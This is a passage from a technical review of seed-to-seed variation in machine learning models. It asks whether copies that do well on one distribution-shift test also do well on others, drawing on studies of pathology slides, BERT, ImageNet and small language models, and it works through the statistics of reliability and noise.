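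| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Random colour changes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The last row tests whether stain is responsible. During training, the researchers randomly altered the colours of the tissue squares to imitate the differences between hospitals. A model that relies on an exact shade of purple then does badly on the training data, so training discourages this reliance. Average accuracy at the fifth hospital rose considerably, and the models differed much less there. One would expect this if reliance on colour was a free direction, in the sense of the earlier calculation, and the colour changes constrained it.

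Even so, some individual runs did much better or worse than the line predicted, and the seed seems to have been the main reason once the models no longer depended so heavily on colour. With random colour changes, the line left 23% of the variation between single runs unexplained. If seeds had caused all of that, averaging ten runs would have left about 3% unexplained, and it actually left 5%. This is a rough calculation that ignores seed variation at the training hospitals.

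Pretraining on ImageNet did not help in the same way. Training on photographs of dogs and kitchen tools does little to teach a network to ignore the difference between two shades of pink dye. The low R² of 0.05 does not mean that pretraining made the scatter eight times worse, because R² depends on how widely the models' ordinary scores range as well as on how much they scatter around the line.

Each of these figures compares the training hospitals with one new hospital, so none is a correlation between stress tests, but they help show what such a correlation might mean. If two new hospitals had unfamiliar stains, reliance on colour could affect a copy's accuracy at both. Training with random colour changes would weaken that common cause, and any remaining correlation would depend on other differences, such as scanners or the mix of patients.

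### Ten slides from one hospital

The fifth hospital contributes only ten slides, and all five hospitals together contribute only fifty. Squares from one slide come from the same piece of tissue and have the same stain, so they resemble one another far more than squares from different patients do. A copy that misreads one slide may get thousands of squares wrong. The large number of squares therefore makes the test look more precise than it is.

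*Accuracy on the Line* includes an experiment on this problem with ordinary photographs of aeroplanes and cats. The researchers built a test set of 10,000 images by altering a few photographs of each in many ways. When the test images came from only one or two photographs of each kind, accuracy on one dataset predicted accuracy on another poorly. With 100 or 500 originals of each kind, R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94. When the researchers built the training set from very few originals and left the test set alone, the relationship stayed much stronger, with an R² of 0.89 from just two photographs of each kind.

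This suggests that some of the variation at the fifth hospital comes from having so few slides. The variation between copies need not be random from one square to the next, because a copy can be consistently good on these ten slides and ordinary on the next ten from the same hospital. Scoring the copies on slides from other patients there would show whether this happens.

### What the last layer can change

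Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, took the ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained and asked which part of each was responsible for its accuracy at the fifth hospital. A DenseNet turns a tissue square into 1,024 numbers, called features, and its last layer then combines these into a decision. The researchers kept the features unchanged and trained only a new last layer.

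Retraining the last layer with a new seed made almost no difference. For any one network, accuracy at the fifth hospital varied by 0.2 points or less. Across the ten networks, it ranged from 60.2% to 78.5%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, close to what Koh and colleagues had found for the complete networks. The seed had its effect while the network was learning its features, much as in the random-feature network described earlier, where the seed matters only through the first layer. A last layer of this kind has essentially one best solution for a given set of features, so standard training reaches nearly the same solution each time.

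But other last layers can do almost as well on familiar data. Teney and colleagues looked for them by training twelve at once with a penalty for similarity. Each last layer has a gradient, which measures how much its decision changes when each feature changes. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Used alone, the penalty can produce last layers that differ only in how they treat combinations of features that never occur in real tissue, so Teney and colleagues also confined each gradient to the directions in which real squares vary.

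The resulting last layers varied far more in accuracy than those from standard training, both above and below the usual level. Accuracy at the training hospitals did not predict accuracy at the fourth or fifth hospital, and the last layer that was most accurate at the fourth was typically not the most accurate at the fifth.

For the first of the ten networks, standard training gave 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 68.4% at the fifth. The best results after the full procedure, which included some further fine-tuning, were 88.4% and 82.5%. These two results generally came from different last layers, and Teney and colleagues picked the best layer for each hospital using that hospital's own answers. A developer without those answers could not count on reaching either figure.

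Of the studies described here, this one gives the most direct evidence that doing well at one new hospital need not mean doing well at another. But it isn't evidence about seeds, because the penalty pushed the last layers apart on purpose, whereas a new seed left them almost unchanged. In terms of the earlier calculation, the penalty changes S, the record of how training moves the model. The experiment shows that the trade-offs exist among models with the same features, but not that ordinary retraining would produce them.

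The table lists all ten networks by their accuracy with a standard last layer at the fifth hospital. The last column gives the best accuracy there after the full procedure.

| Network | Standard last layer | Best after the full procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 78.5 | 84.2 |
| 5 | 78.3 | 79.3 |
| 2 | 78.0 | 84.3 |
| 8 | 74.2 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 73.3 | 76.2 |
| 9 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 82.5 |
| 7 | 64.4 | 73.8 |
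| 4 | 60.4 | 75.5 |
| 10 | 60.2 | 63.7 |

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.78, so networks that started out well mostly stayed ahead. This indicates that some networks had learned features that were more useful for the hospital's slides, but both columns use the same hospital, so the correlation doesn't show whether networks that do well on one test do well on others. Network 1 had good features that its standard last layer used badly, and it gained 14 points with its best last layer. Network 10 gained less than 4, and even with its best last layer it did worse than most of the other networks did with their standard ones.

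Teney and colleagues also checked how many labelled squares from the fifth hospital are needed to rank the last layers. They set aside 1% of that hospital's squares, fewer than a thousand, and accuracy on these had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the whole test. The differences between the last layers are therefore not due to chance on individual squares. But the small sample presumably came from the same ten slides as the rest, so the correlation is weak evidence of how the last layers would rank on slides from other patients.

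### Training longer can help one hospital and hurt another

A second study of the same ten networks found that models that did better at familiar hospitals could do worse at unfamiliar ones. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of each network with ten seeds and saved the layer after each of ten passes through the training data, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained about 24,000 more with a method that encourages differences between last layers.

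Within most of the networks, the models with higher accuracy at the training hospitals had lower accuracy at the fifth. Among the 1,000 ordinary models, this pattern came mainly from the length of training, since the retraining seed again made little difference. In the larger and more varied set, accuracy at the fifth hospital at first rose along with accuracy at the training hospitals, then peaked and fell as the models became better suited to the training hospitals alone.

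The pattern disappears in a more usual plot of the data. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes of training and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line, because accuracy was similar at the training hospitals but varied widely at the fifth. Anyone who saw only that plot would conclude that the two accuracies were unrelated. Similarly, pooling the hundred copies of BERT across five pretrained models could hide what happened within each.

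This may also help explain two of the earlier results. Models trained for a fixed time may have passed their peak by different amounts, which would add to the scatter at the fifth hospital. In *Accuracy on the Line*, stopping each model according to its accuracy at the training hospitals raised R² from 0.39 to 0.77, although the researchers did not establish why.

Teney and colleagues also give a mathematical example of how such a conflict can arise. In their example, a linear model predicts a quantity from several features. Some features have the same relation to that quantity everywhere, and others are more reliable in one place than in another. If the model starts to use one more of the features whose reliability varies, its error falls on data like the training data. Its error on new data rises if the feature's reliability differs enough between the two places. For tissue slides, a particular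 shade of stain could be such a feature.

The earlier reasoning about free directions implies that copies will tend to rank similarly at two new hospitals if that shade misleads models at both. If it misleads them at only one, the rankings may differ.

Medical data do not always show this conflict. Teney and colleagues looked at five other datasets and found some inverse relationship in four of them. One of the five consists of hospital records from different periods, and the task is to predict whether a patient will soon be readmitted. They trained models with ten seeds and several ways of balancing the two possible outcomes. Accuracy on the earlier and later records mostly rose and fell together, and the method that did best on one also did best on the other. The comparison is mainly between training methods, so it doesn't show whether a seed that did well in one later period would also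 do well in the next.

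## How much of the pattern is statistical noise

Most of the studies described so far scored no more than a hundred copies, and all of them used finite test sets. On a finite test set, some copies get lucky and score higher than others that are equally good. This luck increases the seed spread and weakens the correlation between two tests, because a copy that is lucky on one will usually not be lucky on the other. With few copies, the measured correlation can also come out too high or too low. Luck explains most of the differences between copies on ordinary test data but not on shifted data, so it is not the main reason that scores on different stress tests look unrelated.

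### Lucky seeds on ordinary photographs

Picard also trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, and Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. If so, a copy that does well on one set of photographs should also do well on new photographs of the same kind.

Jordan checked this with 60,000 copies of a similar network, each trained for 64 passes through the data. The copies averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test photographs, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the photographs in half and scored every copy on each half. The copy with the highest score on the first half was not above average on the second. The best quarter on the first half averaged only 0.02 points above the mean on the second.

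After only four passes of training, though, copies that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, so some of them really were better. Picard's 10,000 runs were also short, at 30 seconds each, so they may have included some lasting differences, but the range of scores alone can't show that.

Jordan also looked at individual photographs. In one example, 36.2% of the copies classified a certain photograph correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 21.97% of the copies would be expected to get both right, and 21.83% did. Only five of nearly 50 million pairs of test photographs differed from the expected percentage by more than two percentage points.

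### Splitting the spread in two

A short derivation separates luck from lasting differences. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a copy gets example i right and 0 if it gets it wrong, so that the copy's accuracy on N examples is the average of the Cᵢ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances over all pairs of its terms, including each term paired with itself. Across seeds, therefore,

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ),

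where the second sum runs over all pairs with i < j.

The first part, the chance part, is the sum of N terms divided by N², so it shrinks as the test set grows. Each term is the variance of one example, q(1 − q), where q is the share of copies that get it right. The second part measures lasting differences between copies. It is positive when copies that get one example right also tend to get others right, and it does not shrink with more examples of the same kind because the number of pairs of examples grows with N². Jordan proved that subtracting the chance part from the total variance and multiplying the result by N/(N − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of the lasting variance.

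For the fully trained CIFAR-10 copies, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The actual figure was 0.149, and Jordan put the lasting part at 0.033. After four passes of training, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the actual figure was 0.56 and the lasting part was 0.52.

Jordan also explains why equally good copies score differently. As a group, the copies are well calibrated: of the photographs that 30 to 40% of them call a cat, about 30 to 40% are cats. Copies therefore disagree about ambiguous photographs, and each gets different ones right. For a calibrated two-class task with average error rate e and N test examples, the chance part of the variance is about e/(2N). With 6% error on 10,000 examples, that gives a spread of about 0.17 points even if all the copies are equally good. The formula accurately predicted the spread on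 511 two-class tasks Jordan made from CIFAR-10 (R² = 0.996).

### Templates and the spread on language tests

Zhou and colleagues used the same split on BERT's language tests. The table gives their figures for ten copies of the smaller BERT, in percentage points. The last column is the ratio of the two squared standard deviations.

| Test | Seed spread | Chance part | Share of variance from chance |
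|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Spelling | 0.28 | 0.22 | 62% |
| Antonym | 0.89 | 0.56 | 40% |
| Negation | 0.65 | 0.17 | 7% |
| Word overlap | 0.90 | 0.19 | 4% |
| Numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 0.33 | 0.8% |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 0.4% |

Luck on individual sentences explains almost none of the spread in scores on HANS, which has 30,000 examples. Nearly all of the spread comes from examples that the same copy tends to get right or wrong together. In the most closely linked pair, one premise begins "Though the author encouraged the lawyer", which means the author did encourage the lawyer. In the other premise, the lawyer "thought that the senators supported the manager", which leaves open whether they did. This pair's covariance is 0.278, the highest possible with ten copies, so five copies must have got both examples right and the other five both wrong.

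Templates produce many such links. If examples come in groups of m, and any two in a group have a correlation of c across copies, the variance of the accuracy is 1 + (m − 1)c times the chance part. HANS has thirty types of sentence with 1,000 examples each. Its variance is about 228 times the chance part, which makes the spread about fifteen times as wide as chance alone would. This requires a correlation of only about 0.23 within each type, assuming no correlation between types.

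Zhou and colleagues found much less variation beyond chance on text from natural sources. EQUATE, a collection of inference problems about quantities, has one part taken from real text and one synthetic part. The spread in scores across seeds was 0.66 points on the real text, with a chance component of 0.59, and 3.47 points on the synthetic part, with a chance component of 0.31.

Whether the extra spread on HANS is noise depends on what the test is supposed to measure. The spread would remain if the researchers generated another 30,000 sentences from the same templates, so the copies do differ on these types of sentence. But if the test is meant to measure grasp of grammar in general, the thirty types are a small sample, and a copy may just happen to suit the ones the researchers chose. The test is then more like one with thirty questions than one with 30,000, and its spread exaggerates how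 much the copies differ in grammar. The same problem applies to the ten slides from the fifth hospital.

### Lasting differences on shifted data

Jordan next trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The copies averaged 71.0% accuracy on the ordinary test. Jordan estimated the lasting spread on that test and on four others. One of the four, ImageNet-V2, is a newer set of photographs collected to match the original. The other three are deliberately different: ObjectNet, ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of objects) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings).

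| Test set | Lasting spread, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

On ordinary photographs, the observed spread in accuracy was 0.118 points, and lasting differences made up only about 8% of the variance. The lasting spread was five to eight times as wide on the three shifted sets. On drawings it was 0.257 points, so a group of fifty copies will typically include two whose true accuracy differs by more than a point. Jordan could not explain why the differences appear under shift.

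*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* includes a similar check on ObjectNet, a permutation test. The test keeps the number of copies that got each picture wrong but reassigns those errors to copies at random. The p-value is the share of many such shuffles in which the copies' accuracies vary at least as much as they really did. A small p-value means that the real accuracies vary more than luck would usually produce.

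| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (50 copies) | 0.203 | 0.002 |
| BiT (30 copies) | 0.474 | 0.000 |

This agrees with Jordan's result. The ordinary scores look like the result of randomly scattered errors. On ObjectNet, however, some copies are consistently better than others, even though the spread there was only 0.2 points for ResNet-50.

In the speech study by Ginjala and colleagues, the larger accent test made the margin of error for each copy nine times narrower but left the spread between seeds almost unchanged. Recordings from the same speaker resemble one another, so the researchers also recalculated the margin by resampling whole speakers. It hardly changed, because the 8,998 recordings came from 6,048 people. Luck in the choice of recordings or speakers therefore can't explain the differences between seeds on that test.

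Lasting differences can also appear without a shift if training is unstable. Jordan fine-tuned both sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's accuracy had a spread of 0.80 points between runs, but Jordan estimated the lasting spread at only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, and accuracy sometimes differed by more than 15 points between runs. Gaps that large on the ordinary test mean that some runs went badly, and the protocol for studying underspecification is supposed to rule that out.

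### How luck weakens a correlation

Psychologists have long dealt with the same problem when they compare people's scores on two tasks. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, describe reliability as the extent to which a measure ranks individuals consistently. For copies of a model, it is the share of a test's variance across seeds that comes from lasting differences:

R = lasting variance / (lasting variance + chance variance).

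Reliability is low when luck has a large effect on scores, but also when the individuals are nearly alike. Hedge and colleagues point out that a task can therefore give a very dependable average and still rank people poorly. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour a word is printed in, which may differ from the colour it spells. Nearly everyone is slower when the two conflict, so the effect replicates well, but people slow down by such similar amounts that they are hard to rank. Similarly, retraining a model always gives nearly the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so this score hardly separates the copies.

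Low reliability puts a ceiling on the correlation that a study can observe. Suppose that each score is a copy's true accuracy plus luck, and that luck on one test is unrelated to luck on the other. Luck then adds nothing to the covariance between the scores but makes both standard deviations larger. Dividing the covariance by the larger standard deviations gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂).

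If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows this effect in real data. Repeatedly discarding parts of people's results lowered reliability, and as it fell, the measured correlation between tasks tended to fall below its true value.

The D'Amour study does not include this calculation, but the published figures for ResNet-50 allow a rough version. Two copies gave different labels to 16% of the 50,000 ImageNet photographs. If a share q of copies get a photograph right, the probability that exactly one of two randomly chosen copies is right is 2q(1 − q). This can happen only when the two copies give different labels, so the average of 2q(1 − q) is at most 0.16, and the average of q(1 − q) is at most 0.08. The chance spread is then at most √(0.08/50,000), or about 0.13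 points. The observed spread was 0.11 points, so chance could account for all of it, and the reliability of ordinary accuracy could be zero.

The weak correlations between ordinary accuracy and the corruption tests are therefore uninformative about the copies' true abilities. If ordinary accuracy has a reliability of 0.08, as in Jordan's ImageNet experiment, a true correlation of 0.7 with a perfectly reliable stress test would appear as about 0.2. With only fifty copies, the D'Amour study could not have distinguished a correlation that small from zero. The practical advice for developers stays the same, because they can choose only by the score on the test set, and differences in that score are mostly luck.

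The corruption scores are far more reliable. At an average accuracy of p, the spread due to chance on 50,000 pictures is at most √(p(1 − p)/50,000). It reaches that maximum only if every picture is equally hard, so the reliabilities in the table are lower bounds.

| Corruption (ResNet-50) | Seed spread | Largest chance spread | Lowest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelate | 2.4 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
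| Contrast | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| Motion blur | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Brightness | 0.3 | 0.22 | about 0.5 |

Luck in the test can lower the correlations among pixelation, contrast and motion blur by at most about 4% of their true values, so it cannot explain why those correlations are weak. The corruption tests use the same photographs, so any luck with particular photographs that carries over between corruptions would raise the correlations. The effect of luck is much less certain for pairs that include brightness. For BiT, the same method gives reliabilities of at least 0.92 for pixelation, contrast and motion blur, but no useful minimum for brightness.

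The permutation test found no sign of lasting differences in BiT's ordinary accuracy, yet that accuracy had a correlation of 0.47 with ObjectNet accuracy. If 0.47 is the true correlation, then under the formula both tests must have a reliability of at least 0.47², or 0.22. The two results are compatible if the true correlation is near the bottom of its interval, at about 0.13, which requires a reliability of only 0.02.

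For BERT, the correlation between two versions of the same test can be used to estimate the test's reliability. This correlation was 0.8 for both the antonym and spelling tests, so the observed correlation of 0.2 between them implies a true correlation of about 0.25. The length-mismatch test is much less reliable, at 0.3. Correcting for this raises its correlation with the spelling test from 0.2 to about 0.4, though rounding alone makes that figure uncertain. The weak correlations between HANS and the other tests are harder to attribute to chance, because HANS has almost no chance variance in Zhou and colleagues' results, and a correlation of 0.0 stays at zero after correction.

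Copies of current language models would need one more correction. An image classifier gives the same answer each time it sees a picture, but a language model usually samples its answers, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the limited set of questions. In comparisons between pairs of models, prediction noise was typically larger. Experimenters can reduce it by averaging several answers to each question. If copies had a lasting spread of 1 point and prediction noise of 2 points, reliability would be 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, ignoring other noise. Averaging sixteen answers would cut the prediction noise to half a point and raise reliability to 0.8.

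### Too few copies

A larger test set does not make up for having only a few copies. The table shows how far a measured correlation near zero could be from the true one, as the half-width of a 95% interval calculated with the usual formula for independent copies.

| Number of copies | Half-width |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

With a hundred copies, an experimenter would detect a true correlation of 0.2 only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 200 copies.

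An average over many pairs of tests is more informative, because errors from having few copies fall on both sides of the true value. The correlations between different BERT stress tests averaged 0.12. If the tests were unrelated and the hundred copies were independent, that average would normally fall within about 0.04 of zero. A small positive relationship is therefore more likely than none, although the true margin is wider because the copies came from only five pretrained models.

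Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap to estimate the margin of error that comes from testing a limited number of seeds on a limited number of examples. It repeatedly resamples both, recalculates the result, and measures how much the results vary. It can also treat pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds separately. They intended it for comparing the average performance of training procedures, but the same resampling would work for a correlation between stress-test scores.

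The spread is also uncertain when it is measured from only a few copies. With ten copies, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one. This matters little for HANS, where the measured spread is fifteen times the chance part, but more for tests where the two are close. On SNLI, Zhou and colleagues measured a total spread of 0.11 points and a chance part of 0.13. The true total could be smaller than the chance part only if copies that get one example right were more likely to get others wrong. A simpler explanation is that the measured total came out low by chance because there were only ten runs.

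Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, faced both problems. They trained ten networks to read handwritten digits and ten to recognise frost in photographs of Mars. On 100 test pictures, they then counted how often a program could prove that no pixel change below a certain size would alter the network's answer. At one size, the digit networks had a spread of 28.9 points on this measure, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. Le and Cao split the 100 pictures into halves, as Jordan had done, and correlated the scores on the two halves. Depending on the size of the change, the correlation was 0.97 to 0.99 for digits and 0.31 to 0.83 for Mars.

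The correlation between two halves of the same test mainly shows how reliable fifty pictures are, because both halves are supposed to measure the same thing. Luck alone can produce a spread of up to 7 points on fifty pictures. The digit networks differed by far more than that, but the Mars networks mostly did not, with a spread of 5 to 12 points on the full hundred. A larger set of Mars pictures might therefore rank the ten networks quite consistently, although Le and Cao concluded that a lucky seed may not keep its advantage on new pictures of Mars. With only ten networks, the lowest correlation, 0.31, also has a wide 95% interval, from about −0.4 to 0.8.

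### A thousand copies on different shifts

Jordan's thousand ImageNet networks avoid most of these problems. Jordan plotted their accuracies on the five test sets against one another, which gives ten correlations, each with a margin of error of only about 0.06. Three of these correlations are between two shifted sets.

The strongest correlation was between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, at about 0.37 (R² = 0.14). Both contain many sketch-like images, which Jordan suggests is the reason. Every other pair had a correlation weaker than 0.1 (R² below 0.01). The correlation between ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet was about 0.03, which is not distinguishable from zero even with a thousand copies.

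Noise from the limited number of test images lowers these correlations, but a rough calculation gives an upper limit on the effect. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 images, ImageNet-R has 30,000, and the part of ObjectNet that overlaps with ImageNet has about 18,500. The chance variance of accuracy on N images is at most 1/(4N). Combined with Jordan's lasting spreads, this gives reliabilities of at least 0.57, 0.28 and 0.19, respectively. In the worst case, the observed correlation between ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet would be a third of the true one. Allowing for the margin of error, the true correlation should still be no more than about 0.3. The true correlation between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R could be much stronger than the observed one, from about 0.4 to 0.9.

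These networks all came from one training procedure, and none of the test sets contains artificial corruptions such as blur or snow. Still, the results show a weak relationship between two shifts that neither small test sets nor too few networks can explain. A developer who picked the best of fifty such networks on ImageNet-R could expect to gain about a quarter of a point on ImageNet-Sketch and less than a tenth of a point on ObjectNet.

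## Cases where the same copies do well across tests

In some experiments, the copies that do well on one shifted test also do well on the others. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained models to judge whether two objects in a picture are the same, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time. They built four versions of the task, using squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real objects. They trained each model on one version and tested it on all four, which gave one in-distribution score and three scores on shifted data.

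The relevant models started from two networks pretrained with CLIP, a method that trains a network to match pictures with captions. One was a ResNet-50 and the other was a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and compares them. The researchers fine-tuned each network five times on each version of the task. They report that only the order and grouping of the training examples differed between the five runs.

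Four of the five transformers trained on squiggles scored nearly 100% on the three shifted tests, and the fifth did much worse on all three. Among the five ResNets trained on handwritten characters, three scored above 80% on all three tests and the other two did much worse on all three. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. If one copy in five failed each test and the failures were unrelated, the same copy would fail all three tests only one time in 25. If two copies in five failed each test, the same two would fail all three only one time in 100.

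Of the eight combinations of network and training pictures, these two did best on shifted data overall. In some of the others, good and poor copies differed on only one or two of the shifted tests, so a copy that fails on one kind of picture can do as well as the rest on another.

### One solution, found or missed

A network that has learned to compare objects in general can compare two squiggles, letters or photographs, but one that relies on some peculiarity of its training pictures may fail on all other kinds. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the order of the training examples determines whether a copy learns the general solution.

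A short calculation shows how strong the resulting correlation can be. Suppose that a share p of the copies find the general solution, which adds g points to the score on each of two tests. Everything else that differs between copies adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of s points on each test. The correlation between the tests is then

r = p(1 − p)g² / (p(1 − p)g² + s²).

| Share that find the solution (p) | Points gained (g) | Other variation (s) | Correlation |
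|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 3 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 3 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 0.14 |

The correlation is high only if the solution makes a large difference and some copies don't learn it. If the solution helps on just one of the tests, the correlation is zero.

Even a correlation of 0.94 may not show which of the successful copies is best. If one copy in five fails both tests and the other four rank in unrelated orders, the Spearman correlation averages only 0.5. A developer could use either test to discard the failed copy, but not to choose among the other four. The three shifted tests also require the same skill, so they are more like the near-duplicate language tests that correlated at 0.8 than like the blur and snow tests.

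The bracket-reading networks of Li and colleagues also formed clusters whose members gave nearly the same answers on the disputed strings. One cluster counted brackets, another checked the nesting, and a third, made up of single-layer networks, looked only at the first bracket. Networks in the same cluster should get similar scores on any new set of disputed strings, so the clusters would rank in the same order on any two such sets.

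Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. For "The dog that has barked can swim", the model should move "can", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb will move "has" instead. All 79 models were perfect on ordinary examples, where the two rules give the same answer, but they split into two clusters on examples where the rules give different answers.

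The split between successful and failing copies can depend on model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested whether small models that had learned addition could add longer numbers. At some sizes, some copies succeeded and others failed, and the share that succeeded changed gradually with size. By the formula above, a strong correlation between two tests of this skill would disappear once every copy succeeded.

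A copy may also fail to settle on any rule. In the question-forming experiments of *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), some seeds produced models whose accuracy on shifted sentences kept swinging during training, while their accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed steady. So how such a copy ranks against the others depends on when training stops.

### The internal maps of 278 models

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for the cause of such differences inside the models. They pretrained 278 small language models, which differed only in their seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The text identified each city only by a number and never gave its coordinates, so each model had to form its own map of the world. They then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines,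 each joining two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Four stress tests combined cities from both regions in different ways.

The models' average accuracy on the four stress tests ranged from 7% to 50%, although their pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. Only 15 models reached 30%. The median accuracy on the in-distribution test was 89%.

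Yang and Park sorted the models into four tiers by average stress-test accuracy and found that the tiers came in the same order on each of the four tests. Each test contributes to the average that defines the tiers, which weakens this as evidence that the same models do well across tests. If scores on the four tests were uncorrelated and had equal variance, each test would still have a correlation of 0.5 with the average. The paper doesn't report correlations between the four tests.

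Their interventions are more persuasive. In a separate version of the experiment, feeding the true coordinates of each city into the network raised average accuracy from 17% to 90%, so all four scores must have been at least 60%. Feeding in shuffled coordinates left the average at 17%.

They also trained two poorly performing models to reproduce a good model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, these models scored 28% and 27%, up from less than 10%. Training them to reproduce the good model's outputs instead did not help. A model's internal map therefore strongly affects its accuracy when it has to combine the two regions, which gives its results on the four tests a common cause.

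Neither the starting weights nor the data order alone explained the good maps. Yang and Park combined the starting weights of each of ten seeds with the data orders of the other nine, and pretrained the resulting 90 models. A seed's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders (correlation −0.12), or how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02).

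The ranking of pretrained copies can also change with the fine-tuning method. Yang and Park fine-tuned ten copies of Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, on facts about invented people. The training text gave each person's city and each city's country, and the copies had to name each person's country. With ordinary fine-tuning, the copies scored between 30% and 54%. With a method that limits changes to the model's internal activity, the best copy scored 48%, but that copy had scored only 30% with ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who chose among the copies by their scores with ordinary fine-tuning could have rejected the one that did best with the other method.

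### Two ways of scoring an image generator

In some cases, copies partly keep their order across tests. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained 25 image generators with different seeds. They scored each one by FID, which measures how far the statistics of 50,000 generated images are from those of real photographs, so lower is better. They did this with and without guidance, a setting that pushes images closer to the requested category, and tuned its strength for each generator.

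The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Eight of the 25 generators moved by at least five places. Chance variation between sets of images explains little of this movement, because Dufour and colleagues averaged ten sets per generator. Both averages have a reliability above 0.95, calculated from the published spreads.

The generator that scores best of 25 without guidance should score about 1.4 standard deviations better than average with guidance. That is a difference of only 0.07 on an average FID of 7.42, because the generators' guided scores hardly differ. Guidance changes how people use the model rather than the data it is given, so this is not quite a comparison of two shifts.

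### Certified robustness

Le and Cao, whose ten digit-reading networks varied widely in certified robustness, compare their results with Jordan's by quoting correlations between test sets, which are 96.3% for digits and 45.5% for Mars. Readers could easily mistake these figures for correlations between different stress tests.

Certified robustness is the share of pictures for which a program can prove that no pixel change below a chosen size would alter the network's answer. An ordinary noise test covers only the changes that the experimenter tries. The best and worst digit networks differed by 83 percentage points in certified robustness. Le and Cao gave the program five minutes per picture, so a picture without a proof may still be safe, and some of the difference between seeds may reflect how easy each network is to analyse.

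The two "test sets" are halves of the same hundred pictures, with no shift between them. The 45.5% is one of six results for Mars, and the quoted 96.3% is slightly lower than all three results for digits. The digit and Mars networks are separate models, so nobody can compare how the same network does on both datasets.

The digit experiment shows that robustness to small pixel changes is a lasting trait of each network. Testing whether this robustness extends to another kind of change, such as rotation or blur, would require scoring the same ten networks on that change.

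### Different designs on the same line

Correlations are much stronger when researchers compare models of different kinds. *Accuracy on the Line* covers more than 3,000 trained models, from modern neural networks to nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a picture by finding similar training pictures. The models differ in design, size, length of training and amount of training data, as well as in seed. For many shifts, a model's accuracy on the shifted data can be predicted almost exactly from its accuracy on ordinary data.

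The researchers applied the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative bell curve, to both scales before fitting straight lines. The function turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, which spreads out scores near 100%.

| Ordinary test | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of similar photographs | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with fog | 0.990 | 790 |
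| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs, brightened | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite photographs | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |

If the fog and brightness figures came from the same set of models, those models' scores on the two shifts would have to correlate at 0.94 or more. The pattern holds for a wide range of data, but exceptions include tumour slides from a new hospital and some kinds of image noise.

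This is compatible with weak correlations among copies of one model. The invented example below has three designs with four copies each. Each cell gives accuracy on blur, then on snow.

| Design | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 41, 31 | 41, 29 | 39, 31 | 39, 29 |
| Medium network | 56, 46 | 56, 44 | 54, 46 | 54, 44 |
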